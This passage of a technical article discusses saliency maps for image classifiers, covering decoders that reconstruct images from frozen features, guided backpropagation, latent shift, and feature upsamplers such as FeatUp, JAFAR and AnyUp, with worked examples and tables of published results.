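Skip connections bring this about sooner. If s is the early features they carry, the best output is the average of all images that share both z and s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) found in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* that the first few layers of a classifier are "essentially an invertible code of the image". Images that share those features are practically identical, so their average is the photograph, regardless of z. Copying from the early layers is probably also easier to learn, because the route to the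 output is shorter. In the DenseNet-121 example, the earliest features pass through three convolutions, while the 7×7 features pass through six. A decoder without skip connections produces softer edges, but those edges are more informative about the classifier's features.

### Pixel variance and class information

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) gives good reason to doubt that a low reconstruction loss shows the decoder has captured what matters in the image. Balestriero and LeCun took the patterns of variation across a dataset's images and ranked them by how much of the pixel variance each accounts for. In photographs, the top patterns are mostly broad, such as a light upper half over a dark lower half, and the bottom patterns are fine detail. They then removed either the top or the bottom patterns from every image,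 and trained and tested a small classifier, ResNet9, on what was left.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, test accuracy was 45% with the top patterns, which together hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom patterns, which hold only 20%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.) So the faint edges and texture in the bottom patterns were more useful for identifying an image's subject than the top patterns, which make up most of what a viewer sees.

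Squared error favours the patterns with the most variance because leaving a pattern out adds exactly its variance to the error. Suppose that photographs of cats vary only in the brightness of the background, with a variance of 90, and in the stripes of the coat, with a variance of 10. A model with the capacity for only one of these will keep the background, for an error of 10 instead of 90, even though only the stripes separate a tiger cat from a Persian. A model with more capacity would learn both, but Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn the low-variance patterns last, at an exponentially slower rate.

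The mismatch depends on the images and the classes. For images without backgrounds, the features that were best for reconstruction also worked well for classification, even when there were only a fifth as many features as pixel values. The mismatch was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has similar small images but 10 classes instead of 100. It was larger still on TinyImageNet, which has more varied images at a higher resolution. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all increase the mismatch, and the animal photographs that Tagaris and colleagues used have all three.

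Another of their experiments compared pairs of autoencoders built on ResNet34 and trained on ten ImageNet classes. Both models in a pair learned to reconstruct images, but one also had a classification loss on its compressed features. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on training and test images while their classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction error therefore did not indicate which model held the class information.

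These results don't transfer directly to an expansion network. Balestriero and LeCun studied encoders that learn their features from the reconstruction loss. In an expansion network, the classifier learned its features from classification and stays frozen, so training the decoder can't make them worse. Balestriero and LeCun's partial remedy, hiding patches of the input during training, works by improving the encoder, so it wouldn't help a frozen classifier.

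The weakness of the squared-error loss does carry over. Getting large areas of colour right reduces the error much more than getting a whisker right, so a decoder with limited capacity or a short training run will probably produce good colours and poor outlines. This is a problem for post-processing that uses only the outlines. Longer training should sharpen them, but it also moves the output closer to the photograph.

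### What researchers have recovered from frozen features

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much of an image each layer of a classifier retains, using a copy of AlexNet. Instead of training a decoder, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the layer's features nearly matched those of the original photograph. A penalty favoured images with natural-looking colours and few abrupt changes.

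On 100 ImageNet photographs, the features of the new image rarely differed from the target by more than 20% of the typical distance between two images, and at the last layer the difference was 8.5%. Images reconstructed from the convolutional layers were all recognisable, although they became fuzzier with depth. Those reconstructed from the later, fully connected layers had similar parts in different arrangements. For example, the method produced several flamingos at different positions and sizes from the deepest features of a flamingo photograph.

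When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the features of the reconstructions still matched those of the original images very well, but the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. The deep features alone evidently don't determine the picture. Much of its natural appearance comes from the penalty or, in a trained decoder, from what the decoder learned about photographs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using a squared-error loss and no skip connections. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the input but lost fine detail with each layer. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. A decoder given only the 1,000 class scores still recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

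They also trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's, which turned the pair into an ordinary autoencoder. It could reconstruct the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. The extra error with frozen weights is an estimate of what AlexNet lost because it was trained to classify rather than reconstruct. The same comparison on any other classifier could show whether a blurred output is due to the features or to a weak decoder.

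In another experiment, they computed hand-designed features from grey versions of photographs and trained decoders to output the colour originals. Although the features held no colour, the decoders often got the colour of sky, sea, grass and trees right, and sometimes coloured an area wrongly. Detail in a reconstruction may therefore come from the training photographs rather than the features. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) addresses the opposite problem. It describes the reconstructions by Dosovitskiy and Brox as over-smoothed because they average all potential reconstructions, and uses a different loss to get sharper ones.

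More recent decoders produce much better pictures. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, and steered it with the last feature maps of a frozen classifier. They aimed for a natural image whose features match the original's, even if its pixels don't. They reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the classifier on the results. The table shows how often the classifier's top prediction for the original was also its top prediction for the reconstruction, or among its top five.

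| Classifier | Same top prediction | Among the top five | Average similarity of the features (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 87% | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 94% | 0.61 |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 95% | 0.57 |

Reconstructions from the newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, were close to the originals even in colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 had the right layout but often only an interpretation of the content. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged each feature map to a single number before reconstructing the image, ResNet50's top prediction stayed the same in only 22% of cases, so the layout of the 7×7 grid matters a good deal.

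For more than a third of the photographs, then, the reconstruction from ResNet50's features looked natural but changed the classifier's top prediction. The same paper tested each set of reconstructions on the other classifiers. ResNet50 kept its top prediction for 77% of the images decoded from SwinV2's features, compared with 63% of those decoded from its own. SwinV2's features probably specify the picture more precisely than ResNet50's do. A more accurate reconstruction preserves more of what any classifier needs, including classifiers that weren't used to make it.

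Reconstruction from frozen features has since become useful for generating images. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) attached trained decoders to three frozen encoders and compared them with SD-VAE, a standard autoencoder in image generators. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, DINOv2 from images alone and SigLIP2 from images with text, so none of the three is a classifier trained on labels. The reconstruction score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The other column shows how accurately a single linear layer, trained on the frozen features, predicts ImageNet classes.

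| Encoder | Reconstruction FID | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

MAE gave the best reconstructions by far but had the lowest accuracy of the three frozen encoders. SD-VAE was only slightly worse than SigLIP2 at reconstruction, yet its features were almost useless for predicting the class. As with the paired autoencoders, reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much class information the features contain.

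The size of the features also partly explains why these decoders succeed. For a 256×256 image, Zheng and colleagues obtain 256 feature vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, the same as the number of values in the colour image. DenseNet-121's last layer holds a third as many numbers as its input. The loss also included a perceptual term and an adversarial term, which rewards output that a second network can't tell from real photographs. Both terms can lead the decoder to invent detail.

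### Guided backpropagation as a warning

A sharp map can be a copy of the image even when it starts from a class score. Guided backpropagation, a popular method with no decoder and no training, works backward from the score of one class to the pixels, as an ordinary gradient does. But at the network's ReLUs, the steps that set negative values to zero, it also sets negative values to zero on the way back. Its maps are crisp and easy to read, whereas plain gradients look like noise.

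Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained where the crispness comes from. They began with a small network of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. For each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded to that patch, each multiplied by its output weight for the chosen class.

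Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively, and their sum is (2, 0), which has the same direction as the patch. With many random filters, the sum of those that respond positively also points towards the patch.

In a plain gradient, the output weights are negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. The positive weights that remain have about the same average for every class, so the sum reproduces the image patch. Together, the patches reproduce the whole image, regardless of the class. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand ordinary 3×3 filters are enough for accurate recovery on colour images.

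A trained network recovers the image only partly. Its filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so flat areas tend to disappear. But Nie and colleagues show that this filtering is nearly the same for every class in VGG-16. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they used plain gradients and guided backpropagation to compute maps for two randomly chosen classes, then measured the distance between the two maps from each method. The distance was much larger for plain gradients. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient a great deal but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

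An expansion network is less justified than guided backpropagation as an explanation of a class, because it never uses a class score. A map's appearance is also a poor test of whether it explains a class, since people found guided backpropagation maps more convincing than plain gradients largely because the guided maps looked like the image.

### Does good reconstruction show what the classifier uses?

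Someone might object that a good reconstruction reveals something about the classifier. If a decoder without skip connections draws a cat's whiskers correctly, the last feature maps must contain information about the whiskers, and the classifier computes its answer from those maps.

The objection is partly right. If the decoder puts the whiskers in the right place, and couldn't have done so from other photographs alone, then the features do contain them, but the classifier's answer may not depend on them. In the cat-and-dog example, a third channel could record the brightness of the fur and have a weight of zero for both classes. The decoder would need this channel to draw a white cat or a black one, but the scores and both CAMs would be the same for either cat because the weights are zero.

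Real networks have plenty of room for such information. A DenseNet-121 with 398 classes has 1,024 channels but only 398 sets of output weights, so the features in a cell can change in at least 626 independent directions without affecting any class score or CAM. A decoder can use all of these directions, but only an experiment on the particular classifier can show how much of the picture they hold in practice.

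Dosovitskiy and Brox came close to such an experiment when they reconstructed images from AlexNet's 1,000 class scores. They tried keeping only the five largest scores, then setting those five to zero and keeping the rest. Image quality depended mostly on the small scores of the other classes, so the scores that determine the prediction contributed little to the reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise recovered distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the network's classes.

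To find out whether the classifier uses a detail, someone has to change it and see whether the prediction changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple in green and blue, and concluded from the predictions that colour can be very important for classification. A decoder also recovered the colour, but the reconstruction alone would not have shown that the classifier used it.

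Missing detail is better evidence about what affects the class score. The score depends on the image only through z, so two images with the same z get the same score. If the last feature maps are the same for a striped cat and a plain one, the stripes can't affect the score. But a weak decoder may also fail to draw stripes that z encodes. Training a larger decoder, or comparing the result with an autoencoder's, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did, makes that explanation less likely.

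### Shifting the features towards a class

A decoder trained without labels can still help to answer a question about a class if the class score enters afterwards. One method is to change the features so that the score rises or falls, decode both versions and look at the difference. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, by Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), does this for chest X-rays. With a classifier f and an autoencoder whose compressed features are z, the method computes

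z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z,  x_λ = D(z_λ)

The classifier's score for the decoded image rises fastest along the gradient, and λ sets the size of the step. A negative λ should remove the signs of the disease. The value of the saliency map at each pixel is the largest absolute difference between x_λ and the unshifted reconstruction over a range of λ. Unlike the plain reconstruction, this map depends on the class through f. Using the decoder also limits the changes to ones it can produce. Following the gradient directly in the pixels would give an imperceptible change of the kind that made VGG-16 misclassify the panda.

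Cohen and colleagues trained their autoencoder separately from the classifier, so z is not the classifier's own feature map. Adapting the method to an expansion network creates a problem when the classifier uses global average pooling. On a 7×7 grid, the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k is w_ck/49 in every cell, so the shift is the same everywhere and contains no information about location. In the 2×2 example, the gradient is a quarter of the weights, and with λ = 2 the shift adds 1 to the first channel and −0.5 to the second. The cat map goes from 6, 1, 0 and −2 to 8.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5, a gain of 2.5 in every cell, including the empty one. If the decoder were linear, the difference image would be the same for every photograph.

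Cohen and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it passes the decoded image through the whole classifier again. Different filters respond depending on what is in each part of the image, so the gradient varies from place to place. An expansion network can do the same by feeding its output back into the frozen classifier, provided the reconstruction gets about the same score as the original photograph.

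Another option is to remove each cell's own evidence for the class. This follows from the arithmetic of the CAM but is not an established method. Wherever M_c is positive, it subtracts M_c/‖w_c‖² times the class weights from the features. In the cat's cell, with features (3, 0) and a cat value of 6, it subtracts 6/5 of (2, −1) and leaves (0.6, 1.2), whose cat value is zero. The dog's cell keeps its features because its cat value is negative. The decoded images would then differ mostly on the cat. But the coarse CAM would again determine where they differ, and the decoder might respond unpredictably to features that no photograph produces.

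Skip connections interfere with both options. If they still carry the original early features, the decoder can redraw the cat from those regardless of the shift. Shifting the early features too would let the gradient change the image almost pixel by pixel, which removes the restriction that made the decoder useful.

The maps by Cohen and colleagues covered the diseased area about as well as gradient maps did. The table gives the mean IoU with areas that experts marked, for one classifier and 80 images per finding. Each map kept as many pixels as the expert's area contained.

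| Finding | Best of three gradient methods | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mass | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lung opacity | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These scores are low for every method, and most of the differences are small. A difference image may also match a marked area poorly because shrinking an enlarged heart, for example, mainly changes the pixels along its border. Two radiologists who compared the methods noted that latent shift picks out the boundaries of an abnormality. They viewed 240 predictions, half of them wrong, once with the gradient maps and once with latent shift, which included a short animation. On a five-point scale, latent shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15.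 A useful explanation should have lowered their confidence in wrong predictions, but it rose by 0.04, a change that was not statistically significant.

Better reconstruction did not reliably help latent shift either. Late in training, the autoencoder's reconstruction error kept falling, but so did the IoU of the maps. Larger compressed features gave a higher IoU, but the changes in the images became spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease. Smaller features let the method control the size of the heart, but when they were too small, the ribs were not preserved. Cohen and colleagues also warn that any sign of disease the decoder can't reproduce will be missing from the explanation.

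Even when the decoder is good enough, the shift may not have the intended effect. *ACAT* (2023), a paper on medical images, reports several cases where latent shift could not reduce the predicted probability of a lesion to a low value, whatever the step size. Latent shift takes one gradient at the starting point and follows it in a straight line, although the best direction may change along the way. It also doesn't limit how far the new image may move from the original. The paper's alternative takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each and penalises distance from the original. With either method, a large visible change explains nothing about the class if the class score stays the same, so the shifted image's score is worth checking before interpreting the difference.

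## Decoders trained to reproduce features instead of pixels

A feature upsampler is a decoder trained without class labels to output the classifier's own features at a higher resolution. Its output keeps all the channels, so the usual weighted sum of channels produces a class-specific CAM.

Training a decoder to produce features at image size is harder than training an expansion network because the classifier never computes features at that size to serve as a target. A larger input image gives a larger feature grid, but each filter then covers a smaller part of the object, and the features often get worse. In *FeatUp*, Fu, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) instead learn fine features from many coarse versions of the same image. They compare this with NeRF, which reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs taken from different positions.

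### Fine features from slightly shifted images

Suppose a cell's value is the mean of four pixels in a row, 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the cell holds 1. If the image shifts by one pixel, the first 0 leaves the cell and another 4 enters, raising the mean to 2. Multiplying this rise of 1 by the four pixels shows that the pixel that entered is 4 higher than the one that left. A single coarse view isn't enough to locate the edge inside the cell, but several shifted views can narrow down its position. Real features are not simple means of pixels, but they also change a little when the image shifts.

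FeatUp uses these changes in four steps:

1. Jitter the image with small pads, zooms, crops and flips, and run the frozen network on every version to collect coarse features.
2. Predict one high-resolution feature map from the coarse features of the unaltered image, usually with the image itself as a guide.
3. Apply each jitter to the predicted map and shrink the result to the coarse size with a learned downsampler.
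4. Compare it with the coarse features that the network produced for that jitter, and update the upsampler and the downsampler.

Write f for the frozen network, x for the image, t for one of the jitters in the set T, F_hr for the predicted map and σ↓ for the downsampler. The loss is

L = (1/|T|) · Σ_t [ ‖f(t(x)) − σ↓(t(F_hr))‖² / (2s²) + log s ]

A small network predicts the uncertainty s for each location. If the squared error somewhere is 4, the loss there is 2 with s = 1 but only about 1.19 with s = 2. Raising s above 2 increases the loss again, because log s keeps growing. The upsampler can therefore discount features it can't reproduce, but the log s term limits how much. The uncertainty term matters for ordinary convolutional classifiers, since the upsampled features of ResNet50 came out blurred without it.

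The simpler of two downsamplers is a single blur kernel whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The other adapts its weights to the content, so a small but important object can dominate a cell. Both only average neighbouring features, using the same weights for every channel. When the loss is small, blurring the fine CAM in the same way should therefore roughly reproduce the coarse CAM.

*Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper, 2024) uses shifted images without training an upsampler. It shifts the image by a few pixels in each direction, computes the features of each shifted image, enlarges them to image size, shifts them back and averages them. The paper uses the averaged features to find objects and to segment microscope images, but does not apply the method to CAMs. For a classifier with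 a CAM, the method would average the enlarged CAMs of the shifted images. It blurs somewhat and needs more compute as the number of shifts grows, but it would be a good baseline for any trained upsampler.

### The joint bilateral and implicit versions

FeatUp has two upsamplers. The faster one builds on joint bilateral upsampling, an older technique that enlarges a coarse signal with the help of a sharp picture. For a fine position p,

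F_hr(p) = (1/Z) · Σ_q f(q) · k_range(p, q) · k_spatial(p, q)

where q runs over a 3×3 neighbourhood and f(q) is the coarse feature at q, interpolated if necessary. The factor k_spatial falls with distance, and k_range is large when the picture looks similar at p and q. Z makes the weights sum to 1. The original technique measures similarity with a fixed formula. Fu and colleagues learn it instead, with a small network that turns the colour of each pixel into 30 numbers and compares them. Each pass doubles the grid.

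The output takes its edges from the photograph and its values from the classifier. As with bilinear interpolation, the weights in this formula don't depend on the features, so it is enough to upsample the finished CAM. For ResNet50, this requires enlarging one grid instead of 2,048.

The implicit version fits a small network to a single image. The network takes the position and colour of a pixel and returns its features, so it can produce a feature map of any size. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the magnitude of the features. This version gives the sharpest results, but a new network must be trained for every image. To save memory, Fu and colleagues first compress the features to 128 components, which hold about 96% of the variance within an image. They saw no loss of quality, although the discarded components could matter for a CAM if two similar classes differ mainly in them.

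### What averaging does to a CAM

Many feature upsamplers compute each fine feature as a weighted average of coarse features. If the weights are the same for every channel, the effect on a CAM follows from a short calculation. Let a_pq be the weight that fine position p gives to coarse cell q:

F_k(p) = Σ_q a_pq · f_k(q), with a_pq ≥ 0 and Σ_q a_pq = 1

Applying the weights of class c to the fine features gives

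Σ_k w_ck · F_k(p) = Σ_q a_pq · Σ_k w_ck · f_k(q) = Σ_q a_pq · M_c(q)

The two sums can be swapped because a_pq doesn't depend on the channel k, so the fine CAM is the coarse CAM averaged with the same weights. Bilinear interpolation is the special case where the weights depend only on position.

In the earlier picture of a cat and a dog, the top two cells have the features (3, 0) and (1, 1) and the cat values 6 and 1. Two neighbouring pixels lie near the middle of the line between those cells' centres, the left one on the cat's fur and the right one on the rug behind it. Bilinear interpolation gives both pixels a cat value of about 3.5. A guided upsampler might instead give the two cells weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the fur pixel, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the rug pixel.

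| | Fur pixel | Rug pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Fine features | (2.8, 0.1) | (1.2, 0.9) |
| Cat value from the fine features | 2 × 2.8 − 0.1 = 5.5 | 2 × 1.2 − 0.9 = 1.5 |
| Cat value from the coarse CAM | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Dog value, either way | −2.5 | 1.5 |

The guided map drops from 5.5 to 1.5 at the cat's outline, where the bilinear map hardly changes. It also remains class-specific, unlike the output of an expansion network.

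However, the map can't show evidence that is absent from the coarse CAM. Every fine value lies between the lowest and highest coarse values, so the cat map never exceeds 6. If a small object doesn't affect its cell's CAM value, no choice of weights can recover it. The cat and dog maps also share one set of weights, so both can change only at edges in the photograph.

Averaging can put evidence in the wrong place. Suppose a second, tiny cat sits in the bottom left cell, where the coarse cat value is 0. If its fur looks like the first cat's and the averaging weights extend across the picture, its pixels may get most of their value from the top left cell. The fine map would then mark the second cat strongly, although the classifier found no evidence for a cat in that cell. A viewer would probably see this as an improvement, because the map covers both cats.

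The mean of the fine map may also differ from the class score. If 40% of the pixels' total weight is on the top left cell and 20% is on each of the others, the mean cat value is 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.2, while the score is 1.25. One remedy is to divide each cell's value among the pixels in proportion to their weights on that cell, so that each cell contributes as much in total as before. This follows from the arithmetic and is not an established method.

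### Which upsamplers meet the condition

The joint bilateral formula meets the condition because its weights are positive, sum to 1 and apply to all channels. Repeated applications also meet it, since an average of averages is still an average. The implicit version doesn't meet it, because its network outputs features directly. Its fine CAM can exceed the coarse peak, as long as the downsampler can turn the fine features back into the coarse ones, so a small, strong spot can appear inside a cell. Support for that spot would come partly from extra runs of the classifier on jittered images and partly from what the small network fills in between them.

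Published code can contain layers that a paper's formula leaves out, so anyone who relies on the upsampler only averaging features should test the actual program. One test is to set all but one channel of the coarse features to zero. If the upsampler only averages, those channels stay at zero and the remaining one stays within its original range. A final layer that mixes channels would fail this test, and the fine CAM would no longer be an average of the coarse one, even if it looked similar.

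### How FeatUp's maps scored

Fu and colleagues tested CAMs on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer that divides a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of 16×16-pixel patches and computes features for each patch. They froze the network and used 2,000 ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly. For each map, they kept the half of the image where the map's values were highest, blurred the rest and measured the change in the network's confidence.

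| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse CAM | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Bilinear | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| Larger input image | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| FeatUp, joint bilateral | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, implicit | 8.84 | 5.60 |

Keeping half the image for every map prevents a method from getting the best score just by marking a larger area, as Fake-CAM did. But if an object fills only a fifth of the photograph, even a perfect map keeps a lot of background, so a sharper outline has little effect on the score.

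The gaps between methods are small. The joint bilateral version improves on bilinear interpolation by 0.41 points in average drop. In average increase, bilinear scores about 98 images out of 2,000, joint bilateral 105 and implicit 112. With 2,000 images, a share near 5% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparing methods on the same images would be somewhat more precise, but a difference of seven images is still weak evidence. Replacing the implicit version's adaptive downsampler with the simple one cut its average increase from 5.60 to 5.06, which removed most of its lead over bilinear.

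Fu and colleagues also used a different classifier head from the one the CAM formula assumes. They applied a linear classifier after max-pooling, which takes each channel's highest value from any cell. In the cat-and-dog picture, those values are 3 for ears, at the top left, and 2 for muzzles, at the bottom right, so the cat score is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Neither the cat map's mean of 1.25 nor its peak of 6 matches this score. A map from this kind of head shows where the features fit the class, but it doesn't split the score among the cells. The scores may well differ for a ResNet or DenseNet with average pooling.

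FeatUp did better in segmentation, which labels every pixel. Fu and colleagues trained a single linear layer on coarse features and applied it unchanged to the upsampled ones. Mean IoU across classes was 42.40% with bilinear interpolation, 43.41% with joint bilateral upsampling and 47.37% with FeatUp's implicit version. This is encouraging for CAMs, because class weights are also a linear layer trained on coarse features. But IoU here measures whether the features at a pixel match the object there, not whether the classifier relied on that object.

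### Later upsamplers

Four later methods also train without class labels on a frozen network, but each uses a different target or forms the output differently. They are *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025), *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025), *UPLiFT* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2026), and weighted reverse convolution (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Reverse Convolution for Feature Upsampling*).

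| Method | Training target | Output averages the coarse features | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAFAR | Features of the same image at 2 to 4 times the size | Yes | Grad-CAM, segmentation, depth |
| AnyUp | Features of crops from the full-size image | Yes | Segmentation, depth, surface direction |
| UPLiFT | Features at several image sizes, one for each doubling | Yes | Segmentation, depth, image generation |
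| Weighted reverse convolution | Features at twice the image size, and features of crops | No | Segmentation, depth, tracking objects in video, finding objects, matching points |

Only JAFAR's tests include saliency maps. Most of the other experiments use DINOv2, which has no class weights, so they don't show how well the methods explain a classifier.

### JAFAR and its Grad-CAM test

JAFAR drops FeatUp's jitters and its learned downsampler. Couairon and colleagues shrink a photograph by a random factor between 2 and 4, run the frozen network on both sizes, and train the upsampler to turn the small photograph's features into the large one's. The loss is

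L = 1 − cos(F̂, F) + ‖F̂ − F‖

where F̂ is the prediction and F the target. The cosine compares only the direction of the features. The second term also compares their size, which matters for a CAM because doubling the features doubles the class values.

JAFAR upsamples features using attention. It computes a query for each output pixel from the photograph, and a key for each coarse cell from the photograph and the features together. Each output pixel gets a weighted average of the original coarse features, with more weight on cells whose keys better match its query. Because the coarse features are averaged without further processing, JAFAR meets the condition for CAMs. Training enlarges the grid at most fourfold per side, but the trained module can enlarge it from 32×32 to 448×448.

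For the saliency test, Couairon and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. They kept the pixels with positive values and masked out the rest. The table also includes the upsamplers SAPA, which they trained with task labels, and LiFT, an earlier label-free method that computes new features with a convolutional network.

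| Method | Average drop | Average increase | Share of image marked | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 18.5 | 59.9% | 61.7 |
| Larger input image | 48.8 | 12.8 | 38.0% | 59.5 |
| SAPA | 8.5 | 32.7 | 69.6% | 55.4 |
| LiFT | 66.9 | 8.7 | 9.4% | 53.0 |
| FeatUp, joint bilateral | 15.3 | 24.0 | 58.2% | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 30.9 | 44.1% | 73.3 |

These figures aren't comparable with FeatUp's own because the network, the kind of map and the masking rule all differ. SAPA has the best average drop and average increase, but it also keeps the largest share of the image visible. LiFT keeps the smallest share visible and has the worst drop.

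The combined score, proposed by Poppi and colleagues, is meant to correct for this. It is the harmonic mean of three percentages: 100 minus the average drop, 100 minus the share marked, and a measure of how little the map changes when the classifier is given only the highlighted part. JAFAR's lead comes almost entirely from marking less of the image. If the bilinear map marked 44.1% and its other two figures stayed the same, its score would rise from 61.7 to about 72.3, one point below JAFAR's.

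The test still supports JAFAR over plain interpolation, because JAFAR marks less of the image than the bilinear map and has a smaller drop, as a sharper map should. But it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from locating the evidence better. A higher threshold would also shrink the area that the bilinear map marks, and the comparison doesn't test that. A mask that follows the photograph's edges may also help the classifier by showing it the object's silhouette, even if the evidence is elsewhere.

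LiFT's result is a reason for caution about upsamplers that compute new features. Couairon and colleagues say its maps were not meaningful, probably because its training didn't transfer to this network. CARAFE, another label-trained upsampler, failed in the same way, with an average drop of 49.9. It predicts a kernel for each position, so a suitable formula alone doesn't ensure a sensible map.

### AnyUp and one upsampler for many networks

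One objection to the expansion network was that it needs a separate training run for each classifier, and FeatUp and JAFAR do too. AnyUp avoids this with a layer that accepts any number of channels. The layer compares every channel with the same set of learned patterns and averages the results over the channels, so its output always has the same size. This output only helps to choose the weights, which AnyUp, like JAFAR, uses to average the unprocessed coarse features.

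Wimmer and colleagues trained AnyUp on DINOv2 features and tested it on other networks without retraining. On the newer DINOv3, it reached a mean IoU of 62.96% in segmentation, against 62.99% for a version trained on DINOv3. Transfer to SigLIP2 lowered the score by about two or three points. They show example images but no scores for ResNet, the convolutional family that most readers who use CAMs will have.

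The upsampler also has a different target. It receives the features of a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and has to match the features of a small crop at full resolution. The shrunken copy and the crop have the same number of pixels, so the frozen network never has to process an unusually large image. A crop loses its surroundings, though, and a classifier may respond differently to a patch of fur alone than to the same patch on a whole cat.

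Another change restricts each pixel to features from nearby coarse cells. Wimmer and colleagues found that JAFAR sometimes took features from distant, unrelated parts of the image, as in the example of the second cat. Couairon and colleagues argue for a wide reach because features are often slightly misplaced, and averaging over more cells can correct for this. That may be right for segmentation, but a local window is safer for a saliency map because it limits how far the upsampler can move evidence.

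In one of AnyUp's control experiments, Wimmer and colleagues calculated the weights from position and colour alone, without the network's features. Mean IoU fell from 62.16% to 61.97%. Bilinear interpolation scored 59.48%, so position and colour accounted for more than nine tenths of AnyUp's improvement over it. The outlines in a CAM made this way therefore come mostly from the image, as they did with the expansion network, while the values on either side still come from the classifier.

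Their most relevant test for CAMs reuses linear layers trained on coarse DINOv2 features, as Fu and colleagues did in their segmentation test. AnyUp scored 40.83%, FeatUp's joint bilateral version 40.19%, bilinear interpolation 39.73% and JAFAR 39.06%. LoftUp, an upsampler trained with the help of object masks from a segmentation model, scored only 4.27%. It is trained to match the similarities between pixels instead of the features themselves, so its features can drift from the originals. LoftUp did well when researchers trained a new layer on its output, but applying a CAM's fixed class weights to that output would probably give a meaningless map.

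Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse feature almost certainly holds information about detail inside its patch, spread over its channels, which an average can't extract. The image reconstructions by Neukirch and colleagues suggest that there is a lot of this detail. Averaging loses it, but keeps the upsampled features compatible with the class weights.

### UPLiFT and weighted reverse convolution

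UPLiFT, from January 2026, returns to doubling feature resolution in repeated steps. At each step, a small layer predicts how much weight every fine position should give to a fixed set of neighbouring coarse cells. In earlier repeated methods such as LiFT, the output tended to drift further from the original features with each step. Walmer and colleagues counter this by averaging and by comparing the output with real features after every doubling, for up to three doublings in training. On 448×448 images, UPLiFT took 79 milliseconds per image, against 147 for AnyUp and 112 for JAFAR, and its mean IoU on one segmentation dataset was 62.55%, against AnyUp's 62.08%. Its memory use also grows more slowly with image size. For CAMs, its local averaging has the same benefits and limits as AnyUp's.

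Weighted reverse convolution, from May 2026, doesn't average. Li and colleagues look for the fine map X that would give the known coarse map Y after blurring and shrinking:

X* = argmin_X ‖W(Y − (X ⊗ K)↓)‖² + ‖W_λ(X − X_0)‖²

K is the blur kernel, ↓ stands for shrinking, and X_0 is a first guess. The method predicts positive weights W and W_λ for each location, where W sets how closely X must match Y and W_λ sets how close X must stay to X_0. A direct formula gives the solution, so the method needs no per-image training.

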